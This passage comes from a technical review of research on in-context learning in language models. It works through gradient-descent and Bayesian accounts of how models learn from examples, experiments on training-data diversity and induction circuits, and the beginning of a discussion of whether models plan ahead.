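de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, tried to remove familiar categories altogether. The nine tasks included checking whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of zeros, and whether a list of moves leads through a maze. The inputs used as little natural language as possible, and some consisted of arbitrary symbols. De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE with up to 100 examples and collected 1.89 million predictions from each. Because 5% of the labels were deliberately wrong, a model that had learned the rule perfectly could score at most 95%.

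Accuracy was usually highest with 50 to 100 examples, far more than the eight at which Min's gains levelled off. When random words replaced the description of the task, accuracy started low, but with enough examples it came close to the accuracy with a real description. The models must have got the task from the examples, which is better evidence of learning than renamed sentiment labels. But learning doesn't easily explain why GPT-4o did at least as well when every example had a negative label, since such examples can't show where the boundary between the two classes lies.

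Performance on similar tasks also varied widely. The best average accuracy was 94% for finding "abcabb" in a string but 63% for checking a path through a maze, although the same simple kind of machine can solve both. Accuracy fell as the test inputs became less like the examples, especially when prompts spelled out reasoning steps. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, but is not robust.

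This conclusion depends on a strict definition of learning, which requires low error on new inputs from any distribution. Learning theory usually requires it only on inputs from the same distribution as the examples. By the stricter standard, ordinary methods such as decision trees don't learn reliably either, since those in the study also got worse on unfamiliar inputs in every task but one. De Wynter adds that ordinary methods beat the language models' average on half of the tasks. But those methods trained on 2,000 examples, and the models had at most 100. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and the study left out reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering. De Wynter expects those to do better but to remain brittle.

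In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu and colleagues (2025) also take a middle position, concluding that in-context learning goes beyond memorisation but doesn't amount to an independent symbolic algorithm. They found that models can continue patterns made of randomly ordered tokens, which the models can't have memorised, but do worse when the tokens are rare. A general procedure for manipulating symbols would work equally well with rare and common tokens.

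### A language from a grammar book

Learning an unfamiliar language is a more natural test, and Bigelow and colleagues count it as a form of in-context learning. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and others built a benchmark around Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. They gave models a word list, translated sentences and extracts from a grammar book. The best results were 44.7 for translation into English and 45.8 for translation into Kalamang, on a 100-point scale that measures how many short strings of letters overlap with a reference translation. A person who had studied the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. Google reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.5, which could read the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as that person.

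Later in 2024, Seth Aycock and others separated the book's explanations from its example sentences and found that nearly all of the improvement came from the sentences. A conventional translation model fine-tuned on the sentences did about as well as a language model given the book. For translation, then, the book seems to be useful mainly as a source of paired words and phrases that a model can match and recombine, rather than as a set of rules to apply.

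The explanations may still help with other tasks. Aycock and others found that the model was better at judging whether sentences were grammatical and at labelling the parts of words when they gave it a summary of the language's grammatical features. Translation scores also depend heavily on choosing the right words. One could test whether a model can learn a rule from its description by using sentences that depend on a rule the book states but never illustrates with an example.

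### Can a forward pass run a learning algorithm?

If a model fits a new rule to the examples in its prompt, it must do so during the forward pass, the computation that takes the prompt through the layers. In 2022, Shivam Garg and others trained small transformers on prompts that each listed inputs and outputs of a new, unknown function. According to a summary by Rød and colleagues, the networks learned to predict linear functions, decision trees and small neural networks about as well as methods designed for each type. They couldn't have done this just by remembering functions from training, because the test functions were new.

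Ekin Akyürek and others asked which algorithm such networks use. They proved that a transformer can carry out gradient descent and ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line that discourages large weights. Trained networks' predictions closely matched those of known algorithms, but the best match depended on the network's depth and the noise in the data.

Johannes von Oswald and others then showed that a single attention layer can compute the result of a step of gradient descent. Suppose the rule is y = wx, where w is unknown. Half the squared error on the examples is

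E(w) = ½ Σⱼ (w xⱼ − yⱼ)²

Gradient descent changes w by a step size η times the slope of E, in the direction that reduces the error. At w = 0 the slope is −Σⱼ xⱼyⱼ, so after one step

w = η Σⱼ xⱼ yⱼ

The prediction for a new input x is therefore

w x = Σⱼ (x xⱼ)(η yⱼ)

This has the form of attention. Each example gets a weight, x xⱼ, and contributes a value, η yⱼ. An ordinary attention head turns the weights into positive numbers that add up to 1, but linear attention leaves out this step. A linear attention head can therefore make exactly the same prediction as one step of gradient descent, without computing w separately.

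If the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query is 3, the sum of xⱼyⱼ is 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10. With a step size of 0.1, w becomes 1 and the prediction is 3. With a step size of 0.2, w becomes 2 and the prediction is 6, which matches the rule y = 2x.

A second layer can take another step if the first layer also subtracts its predictions for the examples from their outputs. With a step size of 0.1, this leaves errors of 2 − 1 = 1 and 4 − 2 = 2. The second layer does the same calculation with these errors and adds 0.1 × (1 × 1 + 2 × 2) = 0.5 to w, so the prediction for 3 rises to 4.5. Each further layer halves the remaining error. Von Oswald and others found that ordinary training can lead to weights like the ones they had constructed by hand.

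Other procedures can give the same answer. A Bayesian who expects w to be near 0, with a variance of 1, and expects noise with a variance of 5 estimates w as 10/(5 + 5) = 1, and also predicts 3. In this case w is the hidden theme, and learning the rule is the same as inferring the theme. The two descriptions agree on this prompt, but they can differ on another. All of these predictions are for the query 3:

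| Procedure | Examples (1, 2), (2, 4) | Examples (3, 6), (4, 8) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One gradient step, size 0.1 | 3 | 15 |
| One gradient step, size 0.2 | 6 | 30 |
| Least squares, the best-fitting line through 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Bayesian, noise variance 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Copying the nearest example | 4 | 6 |

Both prompts follow y = 2x, but a step size that suits small inputs is much too large for bigger ones. A network could learn a step size that works for its training data but fails badly on inputs outside the training range, so good predictions on familiar inputs don't show which algorithm the network uses.

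In 2023, Lingfeng Shen and others questioned whether these findings apply to real language models. The regression networks were trained specifically to learn from examples, whereas a language model acquires the ability as a by-product of predicting text. The hand-built weights also have properties that real models lack. When they compared in-context learning with actual gradient descent in the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA, the order of the examples affected the two methods differently, and the methods changed the output probabilities in different ways.

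Damai Dai and others reported some evidence for the account in pretrained GPT-style models, where examples had effects similar to those of fine-tuning. But Gilad Deutch and others found that untrained networks, which can't learn from examples, got comparable similarity scores. The construction proves that attention can do a step of gradient descent, but it gives little reason to think that a chat assistant does one when it reads a few examples.

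A more flexible version of the account is harder to rule out. Rød and colleagues describe a proof by Bai and others that one transformer can contain several fitting procedures and select among them based on statistics of the prompt. Such a transformer would recognise the type of problem and learn the particular solution in the same forward pass.

### Is the context a weight update?

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, take a different approach that doesn't require linear attention or regression. Let a be the vector that the attention layer passes on when the model sees only the query, and a_C the vector when it also sees the context C. The feed-forward network begins by multiplying this vector by a table of weights W. Then

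W a_C = (W + ΔW) a, where ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

The network would therefore produce the same output without the context if its weights were W + ΔW. Because aᵀa equals ‖a‖², multiplying ΔW by a gives W(a_C − a), which is what must be added to Wa to get Wa_C. For example, if W = 3, a = 2 and a_C = 4, then ΔW = 3 × 2 × 2/4 = 3. The new weight is 6, and 6 × 2 = 12, the same as 3 × 4. ΔW is a rank-1 matrix, meaning one column of numbers multiplied by one row.

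The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on linear functions and confirmed that the two calculations agreed to within about 0.0000001. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the result to every position in the text, to later layers and to more realistic transformer blocks.

The equation is correct, but it explains less than the phrase "learning without training" suggests. It holds for any network in which *a* isn't zero, including one with random weights, and for any context, including one that makes the answer worse, so it doesn't explain why good examples help. The update also depends on the query, whereas a learned rule such as w = 2 should be the same whichever number we ask about next. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that a single fixed change to the weights can't exactly reproduce the effect of the context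 for all queries.

They also write the effect of each additional token as a step of gradient descent. The loss for this step is trace(ΔᵢᵀW), where Δᵢ is defined by the change that the new token causes. We could write any sequence of weights this way by choosing the losses to match, so the equation doesn't imply that the model is reducing its error on the examples.

Dherin and colleagues fine-tuned their one-layer network on the same examples they had put in the prompt. The error on a new input fell in a similar way with both methods, and the fine-tuning updates pointed in nearly the same direction as the implicit ones. The results could have differed, so this is evidence that the small network's use of context resembles gradient descent. But the network was trained on regression, so Shen's objection applies to it as well.

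### Function learning in language models

Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, return to regression but use pretrained language models, the Qwen-3 family of 2025. They drew random functions from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. A kernel k(x, x′) determines how strongly a function's values at two inputs are related. If the kernel makes nearby values very similar, the functions are smooth. For a process centred on zero, the best prediction at a new input x is

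Σⱼ αⱼ k(x, xⱼ), where α = (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

Here K contains the kernel values for every pair of examples, σ² is the variance of the noise, I is the identity matrix and y lists the outputs. The single gradient step has the same form, with x xⱼ as the kernel and ηyⱼ in place of αⱼ. The inverse matrix also accounts for the information that neighbouring examples share. This formula is also called kernel ridge regression. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) prove in *Context-Adaptive Inference* that adjusting a model's parameters to a context and routing information according to the context both reduce to this regression, provided that the features are fixed, the final layer is linear and the error is squared. A language model is much less restricted than these conditions require.

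Akata and colleagues tested models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights on functions of one to four numbers, with up to 49 examples in the prompt. As the number of examples grew, the models' errors generally approached those of Gaussian-process regression with the right kernel. The two larger models did about equally well, and both did better than the smallest. All three had much lower errors than a rule that copies the output of the nearest example. The researchers take this as a sign that the models don't just retrieve earlier answers.

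Beating the copying rule is a weak test, however. The functions and the noise both had a variance of 0.001, so always guessing the average, zero, would give an expected squared error of 0.002. The copying rule can't do better than that even when the nearest example is right next to the query, because the copied output and the new one each contain their own noise. A model could therefore beat copying by guessing near the average. The model's error also approached that of the regression baseline, which is better evidence, particularly for smooth functions of one number, where the examples narrow down the values between them. With four inputs, 49 examples are mostly far apart, so guesses near the average may be close to optimal. This might be why the researchers found no noticeable difference in error between low- and high-dimensional functions.

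The models' predictions for functions of one number fitted rough kernels better than smooth ones. But rough kernels allow a wider range of predictions, and the researchers found that even predictions made with a smooth kernel seemed more probable under a rough one. After they adjusted for this, rough kernels no longer fitted better in some cases, though the models still tended to predict functions whose values change over short distances.

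The researchers then trained the 8-billion-weight model further on smooth functions, using either correct answers or rewards for small errors. Both methods brought its errors on new functions closer to the baseline. The test functions were certainly new, because the researchers had drawn them at random. But the model may have been applying a familiar method of estimating values between noisy points, and earlier training affected which functions that method suited. If so, it learned each function but recognised the kind of problem.

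### What would show that a rule is new?

Examples alone do not determine a rule. If 20 made-up words have arbitrary labels, we cannot work out the last label from the other 19. Generalising to new inputs requires assumptions about which rules are likely, and a language model gets those assumptions from training. It is therefore more useful to ask how much of the rule came from the examples than whether the model learned it or recognised it.

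Counting bits gives a rough estimate of how much of a rule a model learned from its labels. Choosing among 1,000 equally likely tasks takes about 10 bits of information, and a yes-or-no label provides at most one. Suppose a rule would take 50 bits to specify from scratch. If a model identifies it after 10 labels, most of the information must have come from training, the example inputs or the instructions. If the model needs about 50 labels, it may have learned most of the rule from them. Hahn and Goyal's description length is a similar measure, but it counts operations in a grammar.

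The distance between a new task and the training tasks also matters. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) proves that the expected error on new tasks is at most the error on training tasks plus a term proportional to the distance between the two distributions of tasks. It also cites work suggesting that models may succeed on seemingly unfamiliar tasks when those tasks are compatible with structures from pretraining. Nobody has a list of those structures for a model trained on the web, so we can't measure the distance.

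A cleaner experiment would need a model whose training data the researchers control. The GINC networks failed on themes absent from training, while Hahn and Goyal's networks could combine functions that had never occurred together. Researchers could test a model on two new rules of equal complexity, one built from operations in the training data and one that needs an operation left out of it. If the model learns only the first rule, or needs far more examples for the second, it is mainly recombining operations from its training data. If it learns both equally quickly, it has a more general way of learning.

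Researchers could also look for the fitted rule inside the model. In the task y = wx, they could copy the model's internal record of a prompt where w = 2 into a prompt with no examples, then test many inputs. The model should double all of them if the record contains the rule, but only those close to the original inputs if it contains just a memory of the examples. The number-adding task vectors in small transformers already pass part of this test, since moving a vector along a line changed the amount the network added. The evidence would be more convincing if the same worked in a pretrained language model, with values of w outside its training range.

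## What in the training data decides how a model uses its context?

The GINC networks could only choose among the themes in their training data, while Edelman and colleagues' networks learned to count transitions, which works for any Markov chain. Both experiments used transformers trained to predict the next token, so the training data are a likely cause of the difference. Several groups have tested this by training many small models, changing one property of the data at a time.

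### Looking up an answer or remembering it

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained transformers on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence showed eight characters, each followed by a numeric label, and then a ninth character for the model to label. Because a character kept the same label throughout training, the model could store the labels in its weights. If the ninth character had already appeared in the sequence, the model could instead look up its label there.

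The researchers called a sequence bursty if the ninth character appeared three times among the first eight. Ordinary writing is bursty too. The surname "Lind" is rare on the web, but a story that mentions Marta Lind once will probably mention her again.

After training the model, they tested each ability separately. To test whether it could look up a label in its context, they showed it two characters that were absent from training, with four examples of each and the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. To test memory, they asked for the label of a character from training that didn't appear in the context.

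Burstier sequences made the models better at looking up labels in the context and worse at remembering them from training. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, and looking up emerged only when the data was bursty and had many characters. With 1,600 characters, each appears a sixteenth as often, so memorising the labels takes longer, but the same look-up procedure works for all of them. Looking up was also favoured when characters were a bit like words with several meanings, with several possible labels but only one in use per sequence.

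Large language models can both remember what they learned in training and use new information in their context, and the uneven frequency of words may help explain why. Chan and colleagues created 12,800 classes of characters by rotating and flipping the originals, and made the xth most common class appear with a probability proportional to 1/xᵅ. At α = 1, the ten most common classes make up about 29% of all items, while the class at rank 10,000 makes up about 0.001%. Models trained with this setting remembered the labels of the ten most common classes and could still look up new labels in their context. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow this rule with α close to 1, although Chan and colleagues warn that the best value may depend on the training set-up.

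Recurrent networks never did better than chance at looking up labels in the context on Omniglot, which is surprising given that LSTMs did better than transformers on GINC. The difference is probably due in part to what each task requires a network to carry forward, though the experiments don't test this. On GINC, an estimate of the theme is enough for much of the task. On Omniglot, a recurrent network has to store eight arbitrary pairings before the query shows which one is needed, while a transformer can use attention to retrieve the right one afterward.

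### Seen tasks or all possible tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied a more complex use of context than looking up a label. They asked when a model can work out a new numerical rule. Each sequence contained up to 16 noisy examples of y = w·x, where x is a list of eight numbers and w is a list of eight weights that defines the task. They drew M tasks at random and trained the model only on those, so M measures the diversity of the training data.

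They compared the trained networks with two ideal predictors. The seen-task predictor assumes that w is one of the M training tasks, and averages them according to how well each fits the examples:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, where pᵢ ∝ exp( −Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ² )

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. The all-task predictor assumes that w could be any list of weights drawn from a normal distribution, which leads to ridge regression:

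ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X contains the example inputs and y their outputs. Both formulas follow Bayes' rule, and they differ only in the prior.

Suppose x is a single number, the training tasks were w = −1 and w = 1, and σ² is 0.25, as in the experiments. The examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) come from a new task, w = 2. The seen-task predictor puts almost all its weight on w = 1, the closer of the two training tasks, and predicts 3 for the query x = 3. The all-task predictor estimates w as 10/5.25 = 1.90 and predicts 5.7, close to the correct 6. The seen-task predictor does better on a familiar task. After (1, 1) and (2, 2), it predicts the correct 3 for the same query, while the all-task predictor gives 2.9.

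The training loss includes only seen tasks, so a network that minimised it would match the seen-task predictor for any number of tasks M. The networks matched it for M up to about 64. As M increased further, their predictions moved towards ridge regression and became much better on new tasks than the seen-task predictor's.

To locate a threshold, the researchers trained the networks on more sequences without adding tasks. Below roughly 16,000 to 33,000 tasks, the extra data made the networks behave more like the seen-task predictor. Above that range, it made them behave more like ridge regression, even though the networks had seen each task thousands of times and could have reached a lower training loss by specialising in those tasks.

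Imprecise memorisation of the tasks doesn't seem to explain the results. Raventós and colleagues blurred each task in the seen-task predictor, using the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks, and the networks still did better than the predictor. Lack of training time doesn't seem to explain the results either. In smaller networks, which had a lower threshold, training four times as long didn't move it.

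The threshold also grew slowly as the problem got harder. It was about 2¹⁴ tasks with 8 input numbers, 2¹⁵ with 16 and 2¹⁶ with 32, although the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible rules grows exponentially.

Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian, but it is non-Bayesian only relative to the finite list of training tasks. The networks still behave as if they infer a hidden variable, w, with a broader prior than their data strictly supported. This counts against the assumption in Xie's theory that the model has fitted its pretraining distribution perfectly. Here, the imperfect fit allows the model to solve new tasks.

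### Four strategies in one small network

Core Francisco Park and others mapped the possible strategies in 2024 using Markov chains. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, reproduced this map and traced the circuits behind it. They drew K random chains over ten states, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from those chains, and compared the networks with four ideal predictors:

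| Strategy | What it takes from the context | What it predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting states | How often each state has occurred | The same frequencies |
| Counting pairs | Which states have followed the current one | The same frequencies |
| Recognising a chain from states | How often each state has occurred | The stored probabilities of the training chains that fit |
| Recognising a chain from pairs | Which states have followed which | The stored probabilities of the training chains that fit |

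All the networks began by counting states. Those trained on fewer than about 94 chains then began to recognise chains, first from states and gradually from pairs. Those trained on more chains switched abruptly to counting pairs, which also works on chains that were not in the training data.

For a wide range of K, this general ability didn't last. A network that had learned to count pairs later memorised the training chains, and its predictions on new chains got worse. Memorising lowered the training loss because recognising a known chain needs a shorter sequence than counting pairs does. Chan and colleagues had seen some of their models lose the ability to look up labels in a similar way, and Raventós and colleagues found that small networks below the threshold first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. Aaditya Singh and others studied this transience in a 2023 paper,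 and in 2025 they attributed both the emergence and the fading of the ability to strategies that partly compete and partly cooperate.

### A circuit for recognising themes

Networks that counted pairs had an induction circuit. Networks that recognised chains from pairs had a different one, which Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. Its first attention layer also fetches the previous state, and the first feed-forward network turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ. The second attention layer doesn't search for matches. It spreads its attention over the sequence and averages these vectors:

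φₙ = (1/n) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

The second feed-forward network then combines φₙ, the task vector, with the current state and outputs the probabilities of the next state.

The vector λ has to encode the pair as a unit. The sequences A B A B A B and A A A B B B contain the same states in the same numbers, but different pairs. If λ were one vector for the first state plus another for the second, the average would depend almost entirely on how often each state occurred, so it would be nearly the same for both sequences.

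Averaging suits Bayesian inference because the log odds between two chains are a sum over the pairs in the sequence. A circuit could compute these odds if λ held the log probability of each pair under each chain, but it would also need the number of pairs to turn the average into a sum. The researchers haven't shown that the network works this way.

They did show that the task vector determines the prediction. When they copied it from a sequence generated by chain B into one generated by chain A, the network predicted according to chain B. Over training, the vector's information about which chain generated the sequence rose towards the maximum of 6 bits for 64 chains. Linear decoders recovered the posterior over chains from the vector better than they recovered the pair statistics.

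This is encouraging for research on function vectors because it suggests that a compact record of a task can hold a whole posterior. But the evidence that the record holds graded probabilities comes only from decoding. Swapping whole vectors between two clearly different sequences doesn't test whether the network uses those probabilities. Gibson and colleagues also note that nobody has yet found the corresponding circuit in a large language model.

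The circuit can also handle chains it hasn't memorised. A simplified version with enough training chains and a task vector of at least 100 dimensions (one for each possible pair of states) predicted unseen chains about as well as ideal pair counting does. So we can't tell from finding a task vector in a model whether the model is selecting a known theme or carrying statistics about a new one.

### What sets the thresholds?

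Researchers disagreed about why diversity in the training data makes networks switch from memorising to generalising. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) attributes the switch to how fast each solution develops, while other work attributed it to limited capacity. Gibson and colleagues found evidence for both explanations, at different values of K.

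The threshold at 94 chains seems to come from competition between memorising and the pair-counting circuit. Memorising takes longer when there are more chains, but the pair-counting circuit takes about the same time to form. Whichever circuit predicts better early on gains more influence over the output and receives more of the training signal, so the other one stops developing. Networks trained on exactly 94 chains from different random starting weights either formed an induction circuit fairly early or never formed one.

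To test this, the researchers slowed the network's learning of previous-state attention, which the pair-counting circuit depends on, without changing the architecture, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by giving the network the identity of the chain that produced each sequence, the threshold rose about tenfold.

A second threshold, at around 7,000 chains, probably reflects the network's capacity. Below it, a network that counts pairs eventually memorises the chains, but the delay grows roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains. By this formula, the delay with 6,000 chains is 36 times as long as with 1,000. Above the threshold, memorising should never take over. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation, and a separate estimate from the share of memorised chains gave about 5,000. In the simplified circuit, the main bottlenecks were the size of the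 task vector and the network that decodes it. Removing one layer from the decoder lowered the threshold by a factor of ten.

The threshold that Raventós and colleagues found looks more like the upper one, since networks trained below it drift back to the seen tasks. Making their small networks wider or deeper also raised the threshold, as expected if limited capacity sets it.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes the choice of strategy as a trade-off between fit and complexity. A chain over ten states has 90 free probabilities, so storing 94 chains takes 8,460 numbers and storing 7,000 takes 630,000. The rule for counting pairs is equally simple for any K. But memorised chains fit the training data better, and this advantage adds up over more sequences as training continues. This trade-off would favour counting early and memorising later, as happens for intermediate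 K. It doesn't easily explain why slowing one circuit moves the lower threshold, because slowing a circuit doesn't change the fit or size of either solution. The trade-off could explain this only if a solution counted as more complex when training takes longer to find it.

A model can also make such a trade-off while reading a prompt. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers on chains in which the next state depends on either the last state or the last three. The longer-memory chains can imitate the shorter-memory ones perfectly, yet the trained networks used the simpler statistics when those were enough. Bayes' rule likewise gives the simpler hypothesis more weight in such cases, because a flexible hypothesis spreads its probability over many more patterns. GPT-4 also preferred the simpler rule when its examples fitted both "copy the first bit"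 and "take the majority of three other bits".

### Why copying heads appear suddenly

The race depends on when the induction circuit forms, and it is surprising that the circuit forms reliably. Its two steps, attending to the previous state and matching against it, are useful mainly together. When a network does neither, improving just one should barely help, so training could stall.

Gibson and colleagues worked out, in a model with eight main parameters, that two weak statistical effects push training in the right direction. One is that in random chains, the next state is slightly more likely than usual to equal the state before the current one, which rewards attention to the previous position even before any matching takes place. When the researchers removed this effect by redrawing the second-to-last state of each sequence, attention to the previous position grew with the square of training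 time instead of in proportion to it, as they had predicted.

Once both parts are strong enough, the loss falls steeply. The theory predicts a waiting time proportional to N/log N for sequences of length N, so sequences four times as long need about three times as much training. The prediction held in the simplified model and in a modified transformer, but more sophisticated optimisers and position encodings had effects the theory doesn't cover.

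Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied only the part that copies the previous token in *Phase Transitions in Attention*. They described the attention pattern as a mix of attending to every position equally and attending to the previous one, then calculated which mix is most probable for a given amount of training data. With ordinary softmax attention, in which the weights sum to 1, two distinct mixes become equally probable at about 300 training examples. The most probable mix then jumps from one to the other, and the loss drops sharply. With linear attention, the copying pattern develops gradually between about 300 and 800 examples.

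So the sudden appearance of copying may depend partly on the softmax, at least in this one-layer model. The model's training target was also the copied token itself, whereas a language model has to learn that copying is useful. Lavie and colleagues vary the amount of data rather than the training time, so their jump resembles the bump that Olsson and colleagues saw during training but isn't quite the same event.

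### Does natural text have these properties?

Documents often repeat a template, as in "The bakery opens at six. The brewery opens at noon." A model can predict the second sentence better if it reuses the pattern of the first with new content, and it has to do much the same with examples in a prompt. In 2024, Chen and others argued that such parallel structures in pretraining text contribute to in-context learning.

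Developers can also add such links between documents. They usually fill a model's context window in pretraining by joining unrelated documents, so the earlier ones don't help predict the later ones. Shi, Min and colleagues (*In-Context Pretraining*, 2023) instead put related web documents next to each other, using each only once. They trained models with 0.3 to 7 billion weights on about 300 billion tokens, and compared them with models trained on the same documents in random order.

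With 32 examples in the prompt, the reordering improved accuracy on all seven classification tasks listed in the paper. On one sentiment task, accuracy rose from 83.7% to 93.2%. The reported average rose from 66.0% to 71.3%, but the seven listed scores average 70.1% and 74.9%. The paper mentions eight datasets elsewhere, which may explain the difference.

Results on factual questions show more clearly that the models had learned to use their context better without storing more facts. When the models had to answer from memory, the reordering made no difference on one set of questions and lowered the score on another from 49.3 to 48.0. When the prompt included retrieved passages, the scores rose from 28.5 to 32.2 and from 48.1 to 51.6. This is the strongest evidence here that the arrangement of natural text matters, because the documents were the same.

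Related material has a cost too, since it repeats itself. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, calculated this cost for linear regression with a simplified form of attention. If the query is independent of the examples, ℓ correlated examples are worth only

ℓ × (1 + ρ)/(k + ρ)

independent ones. Here ρ is the variance of the noise, and k measures the correlation between examples, with k = 1 for none. At ρ = 0.5 and k = 2, 50 examples are worth 30. This gives some support to the idea that a language model is right to discount the hundredth similar example, as the persona experiments suggested. But when the query was correlated with the examples as well, errors fell, and softmax attention benefited much more than linear attention. A document that continues the topic of the previous ones is closer to this second case.

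### Is language necessary?

Burstiness, rare items and repeated patterns also occur outside language. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested Evo2, a family of models trained to predict the next nucleotide in DNA. They wrote 100 rules for changing one eight-bit string into another, such as reversing the string or flipping every bit. They gave the same tasks to Qwen3 language models for comparison, encoding the bits as random nucleotides for Evo2 and as random digits for Qwen3.

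In both families, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples. With 128 examples, the two larger Evo2 models got over 40% right and the largest Qwen3 model almost 35%. Always guessing the most common output in the prompt did worse and didn't improve with more examples.

That baseline doesn't rule out that Evo2 copies the output of a similar earlier input, which would often work for rules that depend on only one or two bits. Flipping every bit is a better test because each input has a different output, so the correct answer can't be among the earlier outputs. Evo2's largest model got five of eight trials right (62.5%) on this rule, and Qwen3's largest got none. There were only eight trials per rule, but guessing among 256 strings would be very unlikely to produce five correct answers.

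The comparison between Qwen3 and Evo2 is less informative. The largest Qwen3 model scored only 12.5% on copying the input unchanged, a task Qwen3 models do easily when the examples have arrows and line breaks. Breslow and colleagues acknowledge that their format may favour Evo2, which trained on long strings of four symbols. They present the result as proof that a DNA model can learn from examples at all.

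This result shows that human language isn't necessary, but not that any large body of data would do, because genomes also contain recurring motifs and long repeats. Breslow and colleagues agree that language and DNA may share the properties that matter. To separate the effect of those properties from the effect of scale, someone would have to train a large model on DNA with the repeats removed.

The evidence from images and video is weaker. In 2024, Bai and others reported that transformers trained on natural visual sequences could learn visual tasks from a prompt. Breslow and colleagues object that the prompts were long runs of consecutive frames, so the models could succeed by predicting the next frame as usual. Many other models outside language learned from examples only because their developers trained them on sets of examples.

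### Themes and rules in the same architecture

The GINC networks' failure on new themes fits these results, because a network can memorise five themes long before it needs a more general procedure. Edelman and colleagues trained their networks on an unlimited supply of chains, so there was no fixed set to memorise. The two experiments tested opposite ends of the range of diversity, so neither can settle whether transformers in general select known themes or learn new rules. The same two-layer network can do either, and for some amounts of diversity it switches from one to the other during training.

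We can't place a large language model on this range by counting tasks, because nobody knows how to divide web text into tasks. The model may not have a single position, since some tasks, such as translating into French, are common enough to memorise, while others appear only once. The experiments with uneven frequencies suggest that a model trained on such a mixture will store the common tasks and keep a general procedure for the rest. If so, it should need fewer examples in its prompt for a common task than for an equally complex rare one, and the gap should widen as training repeats the common tasks. Some developers publish their training data and intermediate versions of their models, which provide most of what a test would need.

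## Does a model choose where a text is going before writing it?

The mechanisms so far all draw on text that the model has already read. Human authors also work towards text that doesn't exist yet, such as an ending they have in mind. Research on whether language models do something similar makes three claims, which need different evidence:

- A probe can predict a later word from the model's activations before the model writes it.
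- The model computes something at one token that mainly helps it with later tokens.
- The model represents a goal, such as the last word of a line of verse, and this representation shapes the words that lead up to it.

### Why decoding isn't enough

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict properties of a model's whole response, such as its length. The probes used only the model's activations for the prompt, before it had written any of the response. Dong and colleagues conclude that the model plans its response if the probes do better than a trivial guess. But a request for a haiku already implies a short response, so a probe might succeed just by detecting what the user asked for.

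In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue that a probe's ability to predict a model's future tokens isn't enough to show that the model is planning. If a model only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, even though the task requires no planning. Probes can also pick up information that the model never uses.

Their own definition is causal. A model engages in latent planning if an internal representation of a word or idea causes the model both to produce that word or idea at some point after the next token (forward planning) and to write a context in which it fits (backward planning).

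In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. This is only forward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was. By contrast, in "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the model has to choose "an" rather than "a" to fit the next word.

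### Preparing for later tokens

A model could prepare for later tokens without having a goal in this sense, and training gives it a reason to. When the model predicts a token badly, gradient descent also adjusts what earlier positions passed on through attention. Write θᵢ for the weights as the model uses them at position i, and ℓⱼ for the loss at position j. The gradient is then

Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

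The terms with j greater than i reward position i for helping later positions. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) trained models without these terms, a method they call myopic training. A myopic model can still pass on useful information, but only as a by-product of predicting the next token. Wu and colleagues call such by-products breadcrumbs, and computation done specifically for later tokens pre-caching. The more pre-caching matters, the more myopic training should raise the loss.

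The first experiment used a task that rewards pre-caching. Each position receives a random number x. With probability p, the correct output is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions; otherwise it is the current x. A model can compute each sine when the number arrives, or wait until it needs the sum and compute all ten at once, which is much harder for a small network. At p = 0.01, there is about a 90% chance that the model will never need a particular sine. Small transformers still learned to compute the sines in advance. Their error at this value of p was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for myopic models and 1.26 for always answering zero.

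On ordinary language, by contrast, GPT-2 seemed to do little pre-caching, so most of what it computed that helped with later tokens was already useful for the next one. Pre-caching was no longer negligible in the larger Pythia 2.8B.

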